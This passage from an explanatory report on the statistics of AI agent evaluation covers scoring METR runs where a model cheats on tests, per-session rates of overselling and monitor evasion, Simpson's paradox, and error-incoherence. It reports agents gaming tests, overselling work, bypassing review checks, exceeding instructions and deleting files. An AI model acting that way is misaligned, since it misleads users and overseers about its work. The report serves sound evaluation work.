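| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success instead of failure had raised the horizon by only 42%. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

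Each method assumes something different about how the agent would have done without cheating. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that it would have failed every time, which probably understates its ability. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have done all the work honestly. Discarding them assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the remaining runs of similar length.

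Discarding runs also changes the task mix if agents cheat more on some tasks than others. Suppose an agent attempts 100 short tasks and 100 long ones, and all its cheating runs pass the check:

| | Short tasks | Long tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest successes | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Honest failures | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Cheating runs | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Failure rate, cheating counted as failure | 10% | 80% | 45% |
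| Failure rate, cheating runs discarded | 10% | 50% | 21% |
| Failure rate, cheating counted as success | 10% | 20% | 15% |

Long tasks make up half of the original runs but only 29% of those left after discarding. Giving short and long tasks equal weight again would raise the failure rate from 21% to 30%. That corrects for length, but not for the possibility that the agent cheated on the hardest long tasks.

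Reweighting can't help when a task has no runs left. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Losing two or three of them removes much of the evidence about horizons in that range, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours when cheating runs are discarded.

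Detection affects these scores too, because a cheating run that nobody notices counts as a success. In the invented example, counting cheating as failure gives a failure rate of 45% if reviewers find every cheating run, 42% if they find 90% and 33% if they find 60%. A model that hides its cheating better would therefore seem more capable. METR believes that the wording of the task and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

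A laboratory can avoid relying on one scoring method by publishing the numbers of honest successes, honest failures and cheating runs for each range of task lengths. Readers can then calculate all three failure rates. A laboratory measuring how often the model cheats must keep the cheating runs in the count.

### Runs that hit a token limit

Evaluators usually count a run that reaches its token limit as a failure to complete the task. If the agent had not exceeded its instructions by then, they also count the run as one in which it stayed within them. A low limit can therefore make an agent look both less capable and safer.

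In its scaffold tests, METR initially gave GPT-5 a limit of 16 million tokens and Claude Opus 4.5 a limit of 8 million. Suppose two models with these limits used their full budgets, and each had a 1% chance of exceeding its instructions in every million tokens. The model with the 8 million limit would exceed its instructions at least once in 7.7% of runs, and the model with the 16 million limit would in 14.9%, although their rates per token are the same.

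One remedy is to count only what happened in the first 8 million tokens of every run. METR similarly compared task success by plotting each agent's score at different numbers of tokens and counting unfinished runs as failures. But an agent told it has 16 million tokens may work differently from one told it has 8 million. METR's scaffold showed agents their remaining budget, and METR notes that an agent short of tokens might rush to submit an answer. Running both agents with the same limit is more reliable, as long as the limit is high enough that few runs reach it.

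### What a rate per session leaves out

*SWE-chat*, one of the two collections of coding sessions that Tang and colleagues used, has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. Overselling means telling the user that the work is more complete or better tested than it is.

A session can be a single question or a long project. The collection contains about 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, an average of about 13 prompts and 110 tool calls per session. If each affected session had one severe case, the rate would be roughly one per 700 prompts or one per 6,000 tool calls. If sessions doubled in length and the rate per prompt stayed the same, the rate per session would rise to about 3.6%.

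A rate per session also doesn't show how many sessions offered an opportunity for the failure. About 18% of prompts asked the agent to explain existing code, which gives it little finished work to oversell. The problem is clearer for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens or bypasses a check on its work. The same analysis found severe cases in 1.9% of sessions, but many sessions had no review to evade. If only one session in five had a review, the rate among those sessions would be 9.5%. Nearly half of the severe cases came from a single user, possibly because that user had set explicit review rules.

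Finally, some sessions may be missing from the data. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average success score would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100 if unrecorded, abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero. Including missing sessions would lower the rate of overselling if users abandoned them before the agent reported any results, but raise it if users left because they had caught the agent making false claims.

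## How normalization can make a shrinking failure mode appear to grow

Normalization divides a count of failures by a measure of exposure, and a badly chosen measure can reverse a trend. In earlier examples, a newer agent looked worse because it took fewer steps, because its testers gave it tasks as long as its time horizon, or because it got far enough to have more chances to fail. A trend can also reverse when the task mix changes, or when researchers report a failure mode as a share of all failures.

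### A change in the task mix

Suppose an older agent has a 0.2% chance of exceeding its instructions at each step, and its successor has a 0.1% chance. Each agent does some tasks of 10 steps and some of 200. The compounding formula, F = 1 − (1 − q)^n, gives the rates per task:

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per step | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Rate on 10-step tasks | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Rate on 200-step tasks | 33% | 18% |
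| Short tasks as a share of the agent's own mix | 90% | 40% |
| Overall rate, each agent's own mix | 5.1% | 11.3% |
| Standardized to the older agent's mix | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| Standardized to the newer agent's mix | 20.6% | 11.3% |

The newer agent exceeds its instructions about half as often as the older one on both short and long tasks. Its overall rate is still more than twice as high, because both agents exceed their instructions more often on long tasks, which make up 60% of the newer agent's tasks and 10% of the older agent's. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

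Standardizing both agents to the same mix removes the reversal. The rate falls by 47% with the older agent's mix and by 45% with the newer agent's, although the rates themselves differ greatly between the two mixes.

The overall rate would also have risen from 5.1% to 11.3% if the mix had stayed at 90% short tasks and the rate per step had risen from 0.2% to about 0.54%. Someone who saw only the two overall rates could not tell whether the rate per step had halved or almost tripled.

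The task mix's contribution to the 6.2-point rise depends on the order of the calculation. Giving the older agent the newer mix adds 15.5 points, and then replacing it with the newer agent removes 9.3. Replacing the agent first removes 2.4 points, and then changing the mix adds 8.6. The newer agent's improvement removes more points on the newer mix because that mix has more long tasks, where both agents fail more often.

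In this example, the overall rate rises if long tasks make up more than about 24% of the newer agent's work. A shift toward shorter tasks could instead hide a failure mode that was getting worse. The reversal can also happen within a range of task lengths if the newer agent gets harder tasks in that range.

### A larger share of fewer failures

A failure mode's share of all failures also depends on how often the agent fails in other ways. Suppose each agent attempts 1,000 tasks, and graders count any run in which the agent exceeded its instructions as a failure:

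| | Older agent | Newer agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 400 (40% of runs) | 80 (8% of runs) | −80% |
| Exceeded instructions | 40 (4% of runs) | 20 (2% of runs) | −50% |
| Failed in other ways | 360 | 60 | −83% |
| Exceeded instructions, as a share of all failures | 10% | 25% | × 2.5 |

The newer agent exceeds its instructions half as often as the older one, but this failure mode now makes up a quarter of its failures, up from a tenth. That share rose because the developers reduced the other failures even more. If they had eliminated every other kind of failure, the share would be 100%.

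Researchers often report a failure mode's share of failures because reading only the failed runs saves a lot of work. Multiplying that share by the overall failure rate gives the mode's rate per run (25% × 8% = 2%). This works only if graders count every run with that failure mode as a failure, even when the agent completes the task.

A failure mode's share of all failures is the right measure for a developer deciding what to fix next. In this example, preventing the newer agent from exceeding its instructions would eliminate up to a quarter of its failures.

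### Inconsistent errors as a share of all error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a share of this kind to study whether models fail in consistent or inconsistent ways. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and divided its error into two parts. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average:

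error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

For a set of questions, the researchers add up the variance and the error separately, then divide the total variance by the total error. A ratio of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a ratio of 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent.

In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues explain that they chose a share because total error falls as models improve, and they wanted to know what kind of errors remain rather than how frequent they are. The kind of error matters for safety because a model that consistently pursues a wrong goal poses different dangers from one that fails erratically. But a share cannot show whether erratic failures have become more or less common.

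The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were two multiple-choice exams (MMLU and the science test GPQA), the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curve.

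### Reasoning length and difficulty

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average or, on SWE-bench, by how many actions it took. Error-incoherence was higher on questions with longer reasoning or more actions for all the frontier models and tasks they tested.

Models were also less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer, so difficulty might explain the result. Wrong answer keys could contribute too. The calculation assumes that every key is correct, so if a key is wrong, a model that always gives the right answer is counted as consistently wrong. Models make few real mistakes on easy questions, so wrong keys could account for much of their measured error there and keep error-incoherence low. On hard questions, real mistakes would outnumber the errors caused by wrong keys.

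To control for difficulty, the researchers split each question's runs at that question's median reasoning length. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer runs had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Since both groups contain the same questions, neither difficulty nor faulty answer keys can easily explain the gap.

This still does not show that longer reasoning causes inconsistent errors. A model that gives two answers similar probabilities may take longer to settle on one, and it would also answer differently from run to run. Or a long argument may be able to make several answers to a question plausible, while a short argument can do so for only one. In that case, the pattern would come from the question and could appear with any model.

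In the closest thing to an experiment, Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, a setting that makes them reason for longer. Error-incoherence instead fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget may help models go back and correct their mistakes. If so, it matters why a run is long, because an agent may produce a long run either when it has gotten into difficulty or when it has been told to check its work.

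On GPQA, however, bias and variance were both larger for questions with longer reasoning, and variance grew faster. Inconsistent error therefore increased in amount as well as in share, so its link with reasoning length doesn't come from the choice of denominator.

### Model size and the amount of inconsistent error

On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In the imitation task, where models ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so error-incoherence rose.

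Applying the formula to a single software test shows how this can happen. If an agent passes the test in a fraction p of its runs, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives p, so error-incoherence equals the pass rate.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, p | 50% | 90% |
| Error, 1 − p | 0.50 | 0.10 |
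| Squared bias, (1 − p)² | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Variance, p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Error-incoherence | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that two runs give different results, 2p(1 − p) | 50% | 18% |

The newer agent is more consistent in the ordinary sense, since two of its runs differ only 18% of the time. Its error-incoherence is still higher because its inconsistent errors fell by only 64%, while its consistent errors fell by 96%.

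A higher pass rate doesn't always raise error-incoherence over a whole set of tests. An agent that always passes 90 tests and always fails another 10 also has an error of 0.10, but its error-incoherence is 0. The effect depends on whether the remaining failures are on tests the agent sometimes passes or never passes. This could explain why the trends for easy and hard questions differed.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and reports that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend. The last two rows of the table show how the same results can support both conclusions.

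Graham and colleagues also measured inconsistency without dividing by error. They asked each model 175 short, clear questions, 20 times each. Every question had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. A language model then checked how many incompatible positions each set of answers contained. The 16 standard OpenAI and Anthropic models took a single position in all 20 answers on 71% to 94% of the questions. The researchers designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, so it may miss other inconsistencies. The results are also weak evidence about long runs, because the models answered short questions without an agent scaffold.

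*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper's use of "incoherence" invites readers to think of the word's ordinary meaning. Its example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Such a model would have an error-incoherence of at least 99.9% but would hardly ever fail. The older agent in the table has 250 times as much variance and an error-incoherence of only 50%.

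The critique also argues that the results on model size tend to contradict the paper's emphasis. For Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. The small models in the imitation task failed because they could not follow the procedure, so their bias is not evidence about models that pursue the wrong goal.

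Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's researchers, replied that the relationship with model size is complex but the one with task length is "extremely robust". He accepted that parts of the blog post were sloppy, and his team revised it to make clear that the measure is a share of error. He still expects more capable models to make less consistent errors as they take on more complex tasks. That could happen because the tasks changed, as in the example of Simpson's paradox, even if each model were more consistent than the last on any given task.

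A failure's share of total error can grow while the failure itself stays the same size. In another experiment from the paper, Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias did not change. Suppose a model starts with a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.15, so that consistent errors (the bias) make up 25% of the total. Averaging ten answers reduces the variance to 0.015 and raises the consistent share to 77%, although the squared bias is still 0.05.

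The paper's main claim about length is better supported than its main claim about model size. Error-incoherence does rise as runs get longer, even on the same question, but it is unclear whether length causes this. The evidence on size supports only the weaker claim that the errors remaining in larger models are not reliably more consistent. It does not show that larger models behave less consistently overall, because both kinds of error fell as models grew in the main size comparisons.

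### A regression that includes length

Splitting runs by question controls for difficulty, but a researcher comparing two generations of agents also has to account for the scaffold and the length of the tasks. A regression can estimate all of these effects together:

log(−log(1 − F)) = a + m + s + c × difficulty + k × log(length)

Here F is the chance that a run shows the failure mode, a is a constant, m depends on the model and s depends on the scaffold. The left side comes from the constant-hazard model, in which −log(1 − F) equals the hazard rate multiplied by the length. Taking the logarithm again turns this product into a sum in which k, the coefficient on log length, is 1.

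The value of k shows how failure depends on length:

| Value of k | Effect of doubling the length | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change in F | The agent misreads its instructions at the start |
| 0.6 | −log(1 − F) grows by a factor of 1.5 | Risk grows more slowly than length |
| 1 | −log(1 − F) doubles | The risk is the same at every step |
| 1.3 | −log(1 − F) grows by a factor of 2.5 | Mistakes accumulate and cause more mistakes |

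In the task-mix example, the left side of the equation has these values:

| | 10 steps | 200 steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | −3.91 | −0.92 | 3.00 |
| Newer agent | −4.60 | −1.61 | 3.00 |
| Difference | −0.69 | −0.69 | |

The logarithm of the ratio of lengths, 200 ÷ 10, is also 3.00, so k is 1. The difference between the agents is −0.69 at both lengths, and e^−0.69 is 0.5, so the newer agent has half the older agent's hazard rate. The regression recovers the improvement even though the two agents had different task mixes.

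The estimate of k also helps the researcher choose a denominator. A rate per step or per human hour compares tasks of different lengths fairly if k is close to 1, and a rate per run does so if k is close to 0. For values in between, neither works well, but −log(1 − F) ÷ length^k stays constant. If the confidence interval for k runs from 0 to 1, the data are compatible with either denominator, and the researcher should report both rates.

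Statistical software can fit this equation to the individual runs as a complementary log-log regression, with each run coded as 1 if it showed the failure mode and 0 if it did not. Length should be human task time or the number of steps the task requires, not the number of steps the agent took.

The regression can still give wrong answers. If the researcher leaves out difficulty, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can push k below 1 even when the hazard on each task is constant, as in the earlier example. If the older agent ran only short tasks in an old scaffold and the newer agent ran only long tasks in a new one, no regression can separate the effects of agent, task length and scaffold.

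The equation also assumes that the newer model's advantage is the same at every task length. To test this, the researcher can let k differ between models. If k is 1 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one, the newer model's advantage shrinks as tasks get longer and may disappear.

### Repeated runs and failures that never appear

Ordinary regression software treats every run as independent, but runs of the same task tend to end the same way. If there are m runs of each task and ρ is the correlation between the results of any two of them, the runs contain about as much information as

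independent runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For example, if ρ is 0.5, six attempts at each of 100 tasks give about as much information as 171 independent runs. An analysis that treated all 600 runs as independent would report confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be, and random variation between tasks could look like a trend between generations.

To allow for this, the researcher can resample whole tasks. They draw 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keep all the runs of each task drawn, and refit the regression. After a thousand repetitions, the spread of the estimates shows how uncertain they are. If several tasks are variations on one another, the researcher should draw whole families of tasks instead.

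Rare failure modes cause a different problem, because one of the agents may show none at all. The regression then has no finite estimate for that model, since a lower hazard always fits its results better. But the researcher can still calculate an upper limit. If an agent's true rate is F, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − F)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for F gives

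upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

An agent with no failures in 100 runs could therefore have a true rate of up to about 3%.

Without this limit, a larger test can make an old failure mode look new. Suppose a laboratory ran its older agent 100 times and never saw it delete a user's files. It then runs the newer agent 1,000 times and sees five deletions, a rate of 0.5%. The older agent could have had the same failure mode, because an agent with a true rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing no deletions in 100 runs. The older agent's rate could even have been six times as high as the newer agent's.

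### A falling rate with more incidents

Correcting for exposure can also make a growing problem appear to shrink. Suppose the rate per step again falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, while the agents' total use grows from 1 million steps a month to 20 million. Incidents rise tenfold, from 2,000 a month to 20,000.

With the task mixes from the first example, the average task grows from 29 steps to 124, which accounts for a factor of 4.3. The remaining factor of 4.7 comes from people giving the agents more tasks. Neither the rate per step nor the standardized rate would show the increase, because both are meant to remove the effect of longer tasks and greater use.

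The newer agent is safer per step, and replacing it with the older one would double the number of incidents. But investigators have ten times as many incidents to handle, and the extra work the agents did doesn't help the people those incidents harmed.

### Matching the denominator to the question

The same records can show a failure mode rising or falling, so a published rate should state its denominator and the question it answers.

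| Question | Denominator | What the comparison needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the newer model less likely to fail in this way when it has the chance? | Opportunities | The same tasks and scaffold, and a definition of an opportunity set in advance |
| Is the newer agent safer at the work the older one did? | Runs | The same tasks, or rates standardized to the older agent's task mix |
| How reliable will the agent be at a company's work? | Runs or human task hours | The company's own task mix and scaffold |
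| Does the risk grow with the length of the task? | No single denominator; estimate k | Tasks of many lengths, with difficulty measured separately |
| How many failures will someone reading the logs find? | Steps taken | The same way of dividing runs into steps |
| Which kind of failure should developers fix next? | All failures | The overall failure rate, reported next to the share |
| Are the remaining errors consistent or erratic? | Total error | The amounts of bias and variance, reported next to the share |
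| How many incidents will there be next month? | None; multiply the rate by the volume of use | A forecast of how many tasks people will assign and how long they will be |
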